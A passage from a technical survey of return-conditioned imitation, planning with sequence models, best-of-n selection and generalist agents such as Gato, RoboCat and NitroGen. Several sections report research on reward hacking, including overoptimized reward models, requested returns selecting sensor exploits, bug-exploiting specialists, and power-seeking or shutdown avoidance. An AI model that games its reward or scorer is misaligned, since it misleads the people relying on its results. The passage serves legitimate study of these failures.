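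Keeping only the winning runs misrepresents the environment, because the gamble always wins in those runs. Paster and colleagues proved that a model trained this way can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome in advance would not improve predictions of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The return of a single run fails this condition whenever luck affects it, but the *average* return of a way of playing meets it.

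Their method, ESPER, estimates that average in three stages:

1. One network sorts the recorded runs into groups while a second tries to predict the environment's next state from the group label. Training pushes the first network to make the label useless for that purpose but informative about the agent's actions.
2. Each run then gets its group's average return as its label, in place of the return it happened to earn.
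3. A Decision Transformer trains on the new labels.

In the example, lucky and unlucky runs of the bad gamble are all labeled −2.5, and asking for a return of 1 selects the safe action.

Paster and colleagues also tested a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which the computer adds tiles at random. ESPER won 81% of the time, CQL 70% and Decision Transformer 57%. Training on all five million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not help Decision Transformer. ESPER also led in Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes left one column undefended, but the paper reports Decision Transformer's score as both 0.8 and 0.2, so the size of the lead is unclear. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

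Conditioning on advantage also removes luck, and Kumar and colleagues found in 2019 that this variant worked better. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) explains why. Its method multiplies a reference policy by an increasing function of each action's advantage, and the paper proves that the result improves on the reference under common conditions. In the first gamble, the average value of the two actions is 3, so the safe action has an advantage of 2 and the gamble has an advantage of −2. Any increasing function shifts probability toward the safe action. The exponential function raises its probability from 50% to 98%. Raising the function to a higher power strengthens the effect, and the user can adjust that power after training.

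A third remedy keeps the labels unchanged and tests different targets. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version of Decision Transformer that takes two targets, one for reward and one for safety cost. The actual cost exceeded the target in some tasks and fell well below it in others. They prove that, when the environment is nearly deterministic and several other conditions hold, the gap between requested and achieved returns varies smoothly with the request, apart from small errors. A few trial runs therefore help predict the results of nearby targets. The network still imitates its training data, while an ordinary optimizer uses the trials to search for the targets that earn the most reward while keeping the cost below a limit with high probability.

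### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Hidden causes of success include luck and knowledge that the demonstrator had but the records lack. Such knowledge can mislead a model even when nobody requests a return. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, so the expert always opens the right box. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was in it.

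A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability one half and will then find the prize. To act, the program picks a box at random with those probabilities and adds the choice to the sequence. The model now predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. It treats its own random choice as if an informed expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

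The error comes from confusing an observed action with an intervention. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the chosen box and $o$ its contents:

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a), \qquad P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

The left-hand formula is right for watching an expert, because the expert's choice reveals $\theta$. When the agent acts, the right-hand formula is correct, because "do" means that the agent sets the action itself, so the choice gives no information about $\theta$. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give an everyday example: visits to the doctor are a sign of illness, but sending people to the doctor does not make them ill.

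The error can compound over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best one pays 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert plays the best one on 60% of turns and each of the others on 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by three. But the model also treats its own choice as evidence, which multiplies the odds by six, so each losing play doubles them. In two of the three sample runs in the paper, the model settled on a wrong machine. When the model treated past actions as interventions, all three runs ended mostly or entirely on the best one.

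Requesting a return can cause the same error. Ortega and colleagues point out that the user chooses the target return, so it carries no information about the task's hidden state, but the model conditions on it as though it did. In the first gamble, requesting a return of 10 has the same effect on the model as telling it that the gamble will pay out.

Text generation can have the same problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that guesses the name of a paper's author and then treats the guess as fact in later sentences. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible if the observations make the hidden facts clear.

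An expert who labels the model's own runs can correct the error, much as in DAgger, but fixed records of an expert with hidden knowledge are not enough in general. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own trials avoids the problem because it has access to everything that influenced its actions. Learning from someone else's records is also safe if the learner sees everything the demonstrator saw, as in Go.

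Douglas and colleagues found a related error in how a conditioned model accounts for its own future actions. In a game of three turns, a player lays a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. When players move at random, a quarter of games are wins that open with a heart, and an eighth are wins with three diamonds. A model trained on these games and conditioned on winning therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it opened with a diamond, it would always win, because its later moves would also be conditioned on winning. It opens with a heart too often because the probabilities for its first move reflect how random players would have continued. Retraining the model on its own successful games removes the error in the limit.

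### Imitating success and pursuing it

A return-conditioned model imitates runs that achieved the requested return. It gathers resources or avoids shutdown as much as those runs did, whereas an ideal maximizer would do so whenever that raised its expected return. So the model doesn't fit the description of a reward maximizer well. It is also often a worse agent, because it is too bold when a high return depends on luck and too cautious when a high return depends on a series of good moves.

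The same limitation offers some protection. An agent that maximizes a learned value function tends to choose actions whose values the network has overestimated. In the formula for return conditioning, an action the recorded policy never took still has zero probability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the user can request an exact level of reward to avoid demanding more capability than the task needs. It compares this to a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better actions in an ordinary range instead of taking the single best. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds that when the reward signal is faulty, a quantilizer may collect less observed reward than an RL agent but often more true reward. The strength of this result depends on assumptions such as how common high-reward states are.

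The protection that return conditioning gives depends on the return requested. In a deterministic environment, behavior found in a fraction $p$ of the recorded runs can appear in at most $p/\alpha$ of the model's runs, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of recorded runs that earned the requested return. Suppose a broken sensor produced a record return in one run out of a thousand. If a tenth of all runs earned the requested return, at most 1% of the model's runs will exploit the sensor. If the user requests the record return, all of the model's runs will exploit it. Imitation guards against errors in a value estimate, but requesting a high enough return selects for errors in the reward. A real network may also extrapolate when the requested return lies outside its training data.

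The repairs, advantage weights and maximized value estimates, make the agent more competent by bringing back a learned estimate of what actions are worth, but this also exposes the agent to some of the estimate's errors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also warns that supervised training on rewards may not preserve whatever safety properties a pretrained model had. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately keep a model's mistaken predictions about its own actions to limit what powerful systems can do. Such limits would be fragile because, by their own analysis, further training on the model's outputs gradually removes them.

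## Trajectory Transformer and search over learned models

Decision Transformer outputs an action without comparing it with any other. A program with a good enough predictor can compare actions while the agent is running by generating several possible futures, scoring them, and carrying out the first action of the best one. The Trajectory Transformer of Janner and colleagues works this way. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (Janner, 2023) describes the general recipe as fitting a model that predicts the future from the past, then picking the action sequence with the most desirable predicted result.

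### One model for states, actions and rewards

The state of a simulated robot is a list of measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, and its action is a list of forces. Janner and colleagues divide the range of each number into 100 bins and use the bin's index as a token. A robot with 11 measurements and 3 motors needs 16 tokens per step, including one for the reward and one for the return-to-go.

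A small four-layer transformer learns to predict every token from the ones before it. Unlike Decision Transformer, it therefore predicts the environment's response and the reward that follows, as well as the demonstrator's actions.

Planning needs predictions that stay accurate over many steps. Janner and colleagues trained the Trajectory Transformer on runs of a simulated humanoid and had it continue a run for 100 steps, and the result looked the same as a real run. They could not get a group of conventional one-step models to stay accurate for more than a few dozen steps. A version of the Trajectory Transformer that saw only one past step did about as well as the full model, so memory was not the main reason for the difference. Memory mattered more when they hid half of the measurements at random.

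### Changing what the search ranks

Beam search, a standard way to generate text, keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each with every possible next token, and retains the most probable results. With the Trajectory Transformer, this produces a likely continuation of the run, which is what the demonstrator would probably do. The agent carries out the first action, observes the new state, and searches again. After training on expert runs, this agent scored 104 in Hopper and 109 in Walker, slightly above expert level.

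That agent only imitates. To make it seek reward, Janner and colleagues changed the quantity that ranks the candidates. Leaving out discounting, the two rankings for a plan of $H$ steps are

$$\text{imitation: } \sum_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \qquad\quad \text{reward: } \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \hat r_t + \hat R_H$$

where the $x_i$ are the plan's tokens, $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $\hat R_H$ is the predicted return-to-go at the last step. The network and its weights stay the same. Because rewards appear only once per step, the program still uses probabilities to fill in the tokens between them, and it ranks whole steps by reward.

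Suppose the demonstrator in the ring takes the long route from room 2 in 90% of runs. The long route then has a log-probability of about −0.1 and the short one about −2.3, so the imitation ranking puts the long route first. The predicted returns are −3 for the long route and −2 for the short one, so an agent using the reward ranking always takes the short route, even though it appears in only a tenth of the recorded runs.

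The search looks only 15 steps ahead, so it includes the return-to-go to avoid favoring quick rewards. The return-to-go estimates what the demonstrator would earn from that point, which may be less than the searching agent would earn. The network learns this estimate from recorded totals, without Bellman backups. Janner and colleagues justify the new ranking with control as inference, a theory that comes up again in the discussion of filtered imitation.

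### What the search added

On the nine D4RL locomotion tasks, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, compared with 77.6 for CQL and 74.7 for Decision Transformer. The lead over CQL is too small to mean much. The choice of bins mattered more. The 78.9 average came from bins that each held an equal share of the data. With bins of equal width, the average fell to 72.6, almost entirely because of one HalfCheetah dataset, where the bins were too coarse to reproduce the expert's forces.

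AntMaze is a harder test for this method because a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal, so the recorded returns give the search little guidance. Janner and colleagues replaced the return-to-go with values from implicit Q-learning, an offline method by Kostrikov and colleagues that uses Bellman backups. The search then averaged 84.0, compared with 63.2 for implicit Q-learning's own policy, which used the same values, and 11.8 for Decision Transformer. The learned values make it possible to join parts of different runs, and searching with them added 21 points over implicit Q-learning's policy. Janner and colleagues think that errors in the values do less harm when the values guide a search than when a policy uses them directly.

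The search is slow and can take several seconds per action. Janner's thesis adds that sequence models are limited by the search algorithms used with them. It then presents a model that generates a whole plan at once by gradually removing noise, with an optional function that steers the plan toward high reward. Sampling from this model is nearly the same as planning with it.

### Why the plans stay realistic

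A search for the highest predicted reward will also find plans whose reward the model overestimates. Janner and colleagues compare this to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them. A planner that can choose any action may choose ones unlike any in the training data, and the model's predictions are least reliable for those actions.

The Trajectory Transformer samples actions from the same model that predicts states, which keeps candidate plans close to what the demonstrator might have done. In the reported settings, each action token had to be among the 20 most likely of 100 possible values. The planner also used the most likely value for each dimension of the next state. This prevented unlikely good outcomes from raising a plan's score, but it would also ignore a 30% chance of falling over.

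### Best-of-n sampling

Language models allow a simpler kind of search. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a program draws $n$ answers to the same prompt, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of answers. For example, a quarter of the random walks from room 2 of the ring take the shortest route, so picking the best of 16 walks gives a shortest route 99% of the time, even though the walker still moves at random.

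The KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's own distribution follows from a short calculation. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than the chosen one. For a single draw, every value of $u$ is equally likely. The best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the chosen answers gives

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, and for $n = 1000$ it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so drawing 62 times as many samples only about triples it.

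In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It can be far too high when the model often repeats the same answers. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. They also showed that the selected answer outscores a fresh sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 94% for $n = 16$.

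A more direct limit is that the program can only return one of the $n$ answers it has drawn, so no answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was. If the model produces some harmful answer once in a million samples, best-of-1000 returns it at most once in a thousand runs, even if the scorer ranks it first. Return conditioning has a similar limit, set by how rare the requested return was in the records.

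### When the scorer is wrong

The scorer is usually an imperfect proxy for what people want, so choosing the highest-scoring answers favors those with inflated scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They selected answers with a small model and graded them with the large one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score of the selected answers followed

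$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. The constants depend on the scorer, and larger scorers or more training data gave better results. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall but needed far more KL divergence to get there, so KL divergence cannot be used to compare the two methods.

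Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under common conditions, the true score either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. An engineer with some true scores can therefore search for the best $n$. Khalaf and colleagues also recommend choosing among the $n$ answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen.

Accuracy can fall steeply. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a small language model on questions with checkable answers. To counter the fall, they trained a second network to predict the scorer's internal features on typical answers. This network's error is larger on unusual answers, and the program subtracts that error from the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

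| Test | Scorer, best $n$ | Scorer, $n = 512$ | Scorer with penalty, $n = 512$ | Penalty alone, $n = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The second network, the scorer, had trained only on school math. On the other two tests, choosing the most typical answer without the scorer worked best, so using this scorer made the results worse. A better scorer would presumably do less harm.

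More training data for the scorer helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that selection can raise the average quality by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons the scorer learned from, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with a perfect scorer, best-of-16 gains at most 1.9 standard deviations and best-of-1000 at most 3.4. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further search cannot raise the limit.

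They tested this with up to 8,192 samples per prompt and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did. The best true score grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only 40% over the range tested. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest scorer, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

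### Searching step by step

Best-of-$n$ scores only finished answers. In tree search, the model proposes several next steps, and the program scores the partial solutions and spends more samples on the promising ones. This requires a scorer that can rate a single step of reasoning.

Selecting at every step can move the output much further from the model's distribution than selecting once. Suppose a solution has 15 steps and the program keeps the best of 16 proposals at each step, 240 proposals in all. The bounds on KL divergence for the steps add up to 15 × 1.84, or about 27.5, compared with 4.5 for choosing once among 240 complete solutions. The stepwise search can make a particular solution up to $16^{15}$ times as likely, about a billion billion, so a low probability under the model no longer does much to keep a solution from being chosen. Each step must still be one the model would plausibly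 propose.

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) applied tree search to a language model that shops on a simulated website. At each page, the model proposes several actions and ranks them. The program tries one, lets the model continue to the end, and updates its estimate of the value of every action along the way according to whether the purchase was correct. The search raised the success rate from 28.6% to 48.4% without changing the network, compared with a human average of 50.0%.

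Putta and colleagues describe trials in which the website itself scores the purchase at the end. A real shopping assistant would not have such a perfect scorer. The search must also be able to undo its actions, and the researchers warn that this kind of trial and error is risky when mistakes matter, as with bank transfers.

Recent surveys find the same dependence on the scorer. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that if a model's first answer is reasonable, having the model revise it may be more efficient than a complex search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) reports clear gains in reasoning, along with heavy use of computation and a persistent gap between learned scorers and perfect checkers. Automatic ways to train step-by-step scorers are still confined to narrow fields such as mathematics.

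### Compressing a search into a predictor

A predictor can also learn from the results of a search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches many moves ahead. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which took about 8,900 days of computing time and produced 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, the program rates every legal move with the network and plays the highest-rated one, without looking at any later moves.

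The agent reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of whose starting positions had been in its training data. Against other programs, its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish under the time limit used for the training data, so the network had learned most but not all of the search's playing ability.

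The agent played without search except when many moves looked almost certain to win. In those positions it tended to switch between plans and sometimes failed to finish the game, so Ruoss and colleagues consulted Stockfish instead.

Stockfish did most of this agent's optimization before training, but a little remains at run time, when the program picks the highest-rated move. Ruoss and colleagues also trained clones that predict Stockfish's chosen move. A small clone solved 65.7% of the puzzles, against 83.3% for a value predictor of the same size. They attribute most of the gap to the amount of data, since the clone gets one example per position instead of one per legal move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network that learned through self-play with tree search and plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone,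 without comparing values. This doesn't settle whether such networks look ahead internally.

A network trained to imitate a search adapts less well than the search itself, which can work out good moves from new rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of the engine. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. In Horde, where one side has only pawns and the other wins by capturing them all, it came last. Its moves there were still legal 96% of the time, so it had learned how the pieces move much better than how to pursue an unfamiliar goal.

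A model can also train on the results of its searches and then search again at run time. Putta and colleagues had a language model book restaurant tables on a live website, where it succeeded 18.6% of the time. Imitating its own successful runs raised this to 67.2%, and further training on comparisons between branches of its searches raised it to 81.7%. Adding search at run time raised it to 95.4%. But *TreeRL* (2025), which builds tree search into reinforcement learning, cites evidence that training on stored searches can lead to reward hacking.

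Each round of compression also weakens the predictor's limit on the search. If a network learns to reproduce its own best-of-16 answers exactly, and the program again takes the best of 16, an answer can become 256 times as likely as it was under the original network. Switching off the search then undoes only the latest round of selection.

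## Gato: one network imitating hundreds of specialist agents

Lee and colleagues' multi-game model played 41 Atari games with one set of weights. Gato, which DeepMind had presented slightly earlier, in May 2022, handled a much more varied set of tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained this single network on 604 tasks, including Atari games, 3D mazes, simulated robots, a real robot arm that stacks blocks, image captioning and conversation. Gato imitates behavior that came mostly from agents trained by reinforcement learning. It does not take a desired return as input and does not search.

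### Turning everything into tokens

To train one transformer on all of this, Reed and colleagues wrote every kind of data as one sequence. Text becomes word pieces numbered 0 to 31,999. A continuous value, such as a joint angle or motor torque, goes into one of 1,024 bins, numbered 32,000 to 33,023. Button presses are whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, which also stand for word pieces, so their meaning depends on context. Gato cuts images into 16-by-16-pixel squares, and a small convolutional network turns each square into a vector.

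Actions already lie between −1 and 1, so their bins are equally wide, at about 0.002. A torque of 0.25 falls in bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. Observations can be much larger, so the program first compresses them with

$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(100|x| + 1)}{\log(25{,}601)}$$

This maps 0.1 to 0.24, 1 to 0.45 and 256 to 1. Nearly half of the bins therefore cover values between −1 and 1, where they can record fine differences.

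The loss is the usual cross-entropy with a mask:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l} m_l \log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

Here $s_l$ is the token at position $l$, and $m_l$ is 1 if that token is text or a recorded action and 0 otherwise. Gato reads images and joint angles but never learns to predict them, so a program can't use it to compare possible futures the way Janner and colleagues did with the Trajectory Transformer. The sequences also contain no rewards, so the user can't ask for a particular score.

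Gato has 1.2 billion parameters and reads 1,024 tokens at a time. Reed and colleagues kept the model small enough to control a robot in real time. Training took about four days and covered roughly 520 billion tokens.

### One step of control

Many tasks look alike at the start, and Gato receives no label that identifies the task, so it gets a demonstration instead. During training, a quarter of the sequences began with a piece of another run by the same agent on the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the run, where the goal is often visible. When Gato runs, the sequence starts with the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. Reed and colleagues add that this reduces the self-delusion described by Ortega and colleagues, because Gato can identify the task from the demonstration and doesn't have to infer it from its own actions.

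In the simulated block-stacking task, two cameras each produce an image of 128 by 128 pixels, and the two images are divided into 128 squares in total. The program adds tokens for the arm's joint angles and the gripper's position, followed by a separator. Gato then outputs the action one token at a time, with four tokens for the arm's velocity and one for the gripper. The program converts these tokens back into numbers, sends them to the arm, and appends the next observation. The cycle repeats 20 times per simulated second.

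At this rate, the 1,024-token window covers at most seven steps, or about a third of a second, so a demonstration in the prompt can't be any longer than that. Reed and colleagues found that different kinds of prompts gave very similar results and that prompting did not significantly help Gato in new environments. Large language models could already learn some new tasks from examples in the prompt, but Gato had to be retrained to learn new tasks.

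A real robot arm keeps moving while the network computes, so Reed and colleagues cut the context to a single step and had the network output all parts of the action at once. Each step still took about 0.01 seconds longer than the 0.05 seconds available.

### Where the demonstrations came from

For most control tasks, a specialist agent learned the task by RL while Reed and colleagues recorded some of its experience. The specialist for each Atari game trained for 200 million steps. The main exception is BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in a grid world, where a scripted program with access to hidden information supplied optimal solutions. By weight, about three quarters of Gato's training data came from RL agents, 9% from the scripted program, and 15% from text and images.

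Reed and colleagues then kept only the runs whose return was at least 80% of the expert's. They defined the expert's return as its best average over a long stretch of up to 1,000 consecutive runs, so one lucky run could not determine the cutoff. For the real robot, they kept only runs that ended in a successful stack.

Reed and colleagues recorded about 20,000 runs for each of 51 Atari games, or roughly a million in total, but list only 63,400 in the training set. If the filter accounts for the difference, it removed about 94% of the runs. They report that filtering was effective but not how much it helped.

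Gato used no reinforcement learning in the sense that no reward appears in its loss and it never learned from its own trials. "A Generalist Agent" acknowledges this and adds that nothing in principle prevents training Gato with RL. But RL had already found the behavior that Gato copied, and the filter then selected the best of it by score. This training-time selection took place before Gato's own training began. Gato shows that one network can learn hundreds of policies by imitation, but not that imitation could have produced those policies without RL.

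The selection could also pass on faults. If a specialist had found a bug that raised its score in a game, the runs that exploited the bug would have passed the filter easily, and Gato would have learned to imitate them without representing the score at all. But Gato has no access to the specialists' value estimates, so it can't use them to find new ways of scoring.

### How well it imitated

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task. It scored above half of the expert's level on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0. (Their list of datasets contains 596 control tasks, so the total seems to include the eight text and image datasets.) The average varied widely between domains:

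| Domain | Tasks | Average score (expert = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab (3D mazes) | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 68.0 |
| Procgen (games with generated levels) | 16 | 60.8 |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9 |
| DeepMind Control Suite, from images | 28 | 26.3 |

The headline count depends heavily on DeepMind Lab, which supplies more than 40% of the tasks. Most of its levels are handcrafted, and each handcrafted level has almost the same map in every run, with changes to details such as wall color. Sokoban is a better test of foresight because some moves can't be undone. Gato reached 68% of the expert's score on it without any search, but it may have learned which moves the expert avoids instead of working out their consequences.

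Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. In the other seven games, the specialists that supplied the data were below human level, so the Atari-only network reached human level in every game where they had. Sharing one network among hundreds of tasks evidently reduced Gato's skill. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network would recover the lost skill.

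"A Generalist Agent" compares three versions of Gato, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same amount of training data, the larger networks consistently scored higher. This supports the claim that performance improves with size, but three sizes, each trained once, can't show how far the trend continues.

### Learning new tasks

A generalist is more useful if training on old tasks helps it learn new ones. Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data and fine-tuned the 364-million-parameter network on 1 to 1,000 demonstrations of each. They compared it with networks that had previously trained only on data from the new task's domain, only on text and images, or on nothing.

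In two tasks without images, swinging up a pole and assembling parts with a robot arm, pretraining on all the domains worked best. Pretraining on text and images alone made no difference in the first task and hurt performance in the second. In a maze task where the agent collects apples in a set order, pretraining on other mazes was enough to get close to the maximum score, and adding the other domains brought no visible improvement. Text and images alone also helped in this task, perhaps because the mazes look somewhat like photographs. In the Atari game Boxing, the network without pretraining seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

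All the stacking data in Gato's training showed a red block going onto a blue one. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 human demonstrations of a new task, stacking blue on green, in under three hours. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded 60% of the time on a real robot. A network trained from scratch to imitate the blue-on-green data succeeded 0.5% of the time, or once in 200 attempts.

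This comparison shows that earlier training helped a great deal, but not that its variety mattered, because Gato had already seen thousands of runs in which the same kind of arm stacked blocks. In another experiment, with simulated stacking, a network pretrained only on stacking data did best overall, ahead of the one trained on everything. With enough fine-tuning on the original red-on-blue task, Gato outperformed the agent it was copying.

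### Reception in 2022

Nando de Freitas, who oversaw the project, wrote on Twitter that "the Game is Over" and that it was all about scale now. He saw the remaining work as making such models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory, more kinds of input and new sources of data. The paper draws a similar but more restrained conclusion, that scaling up and refining this basic approach can produce a useful general-purpose agent.

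The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, replied that larger models had not become reliable and that scale was no substitute for new ideas. He pointed to a photograph of a baseball pitcher for which Gato produced three different captions, two of which mentioned players who weren't in the picture. Others noted that Gato rarely did better than the specialists it copied, and that a larger version might therefore only come closer to matching them.

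People concerned with AI safety were also divided. Around the time of the announcement, the estimated arrival of general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved about ten years closer, to 2035, although several other large models had also appeared that spring. Some readers took Gato's weak transfer between tasks as a sign that AI would develop into many specialized services, as Drexler had suggested, which they thought would be less dangerous. Others usually replied that Gato was tiny compared with the language models of the day and cheap to train, so its scaling curve mattered more than its scores. That curve had only three points, so it was weak evidence for either side.

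Reed and colleagues warn that people may place too much trust in a machine with a body, and that behavior learned in one setting, such as fighting in an arcade game, could appear in another where it does harm. They also expect general AI to become harder to make safe when one system controls many kinds of bodies, and they call for more work on aligning such systems with human values. They cite Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, whose arguments mostly concern agents that pursue objectives, but they don't discuss whether imitation changes those arguments. At the time, DeepMind was not offering Gato to any users.

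### Successors that kept to imitation

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), DeepMind's next system in this line, controlled only robot arms. It used Gato's architecture with two main changes. The network receives an image of the finished task instead of a demonstration, and it learns to predict what the cameras will show five steps later. Any run can serve as an example of how to reach its own last image, so even failed attempts provide usable training data.

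A version trained only on stacking and building tasks succeeded 88% of the time at placing a blue object on a green one, compared with 60% for Gato, after both were fine-tuned on the same 500 demonstrations. The image encoder had also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training data alone. But the result suggests that training on closely related tasks helped a stacking robot more than training on Atari and conversation.

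Bousmalis and colleagues also used RoboCat to generate some of its own training data. They fine-tuned it on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task, ran it on the task with real robots, and added recordings of its attempts to the training data for the next version. A separate network, trained on human labels, classified each attempt as a success or failure. In a small test, adding these recordings to the human demonstrations improved performance on all four tasks tested.

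RoboCat's loss contains no reward, but Bousmalis and colleagues acknowledge that the loop partially "implements a reinforcement learning loop". They list power-seeking among the concerns this raises, citing Turner and colleagues. In response, they point out that people start and stop the data collection and that the network doesn't change while it controls a robot. They ran the loop once.

RoboCat still learned partly from RL specialists in simulation. Two recent game-playing systems imitate human players instead. The model in *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) learned from recorded human play and from public videos, with a second network estimating which keys the players had pressed. It plays simple Roblox games and old MS-DOS titles competently but not yet at expert level.

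In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) read players' actions directly from video. Some players' broadcasts show a controller in the corner of the screen, with buttons that light up when pressed. A program recovered the button presses from these images with 96% accuracy, which yielded 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. The network learned by behavior cloning alone. It outputs 16 actions at a time as continuous values by gradually removing noise, instead of predicting tokens.

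This is a cleaner test of imitation than Gato, because no RL agent supplied the data. Magne and colleagues discarded stretches in which the player was mostly idle but did not filter by score. There is still some selection in who makes such videos, because controller displays began among speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, and only later spread to casual players.

Without further training, NitroGen completed a fair share of short tasks in ten commercial games, including in levels newly generated for each run. After fine-tuning on a game left out of its training, it did about 10% better on average than a network trained from scratch on the same data, and up to 52% better on some kinds of task when data was scarce. The tasks last a few minutes at most, and the network sees only a single frame because seeing more didn't help, so the results are little evidence of how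 well it would pursue long-term goals.

Training one network on very different tasks can still hurt its performance. In *OmniActor*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict recorded actions both on computer screens and for a robot arm. Simply mixing the two kinds of data made performance worse. The training updates agreed in the early layers but conflicted in the later ones. Yang and colleagues therefore shared the early layers and gave each kind of task its own later layers, and the combined model then beat models trained on either kind alone. But this design requires knowing in advance which kind of task the model faces, whereas Gato was supposed to infer that from context.

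### Successors that added reinforcement learning

In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) took up the option that Reed and colleagues had left open. They took a pretrained model for text and images and first trained it to imitate 2.2 million successful runs from robots, games, navigation and phone apps. They then trained it in three simulated domains with PPO, a standard RL algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy, while continuing some of the imitation training. Results are success rates, except for Procgen, where scores are percentages of the expert's score.

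| Domain | Imitation only | With RL added |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects in a house | 60.5 | 82.5 |
| Procgen games | 36.1 | 44.0 |
| Planning household chores | 15.5 | 50.0 |
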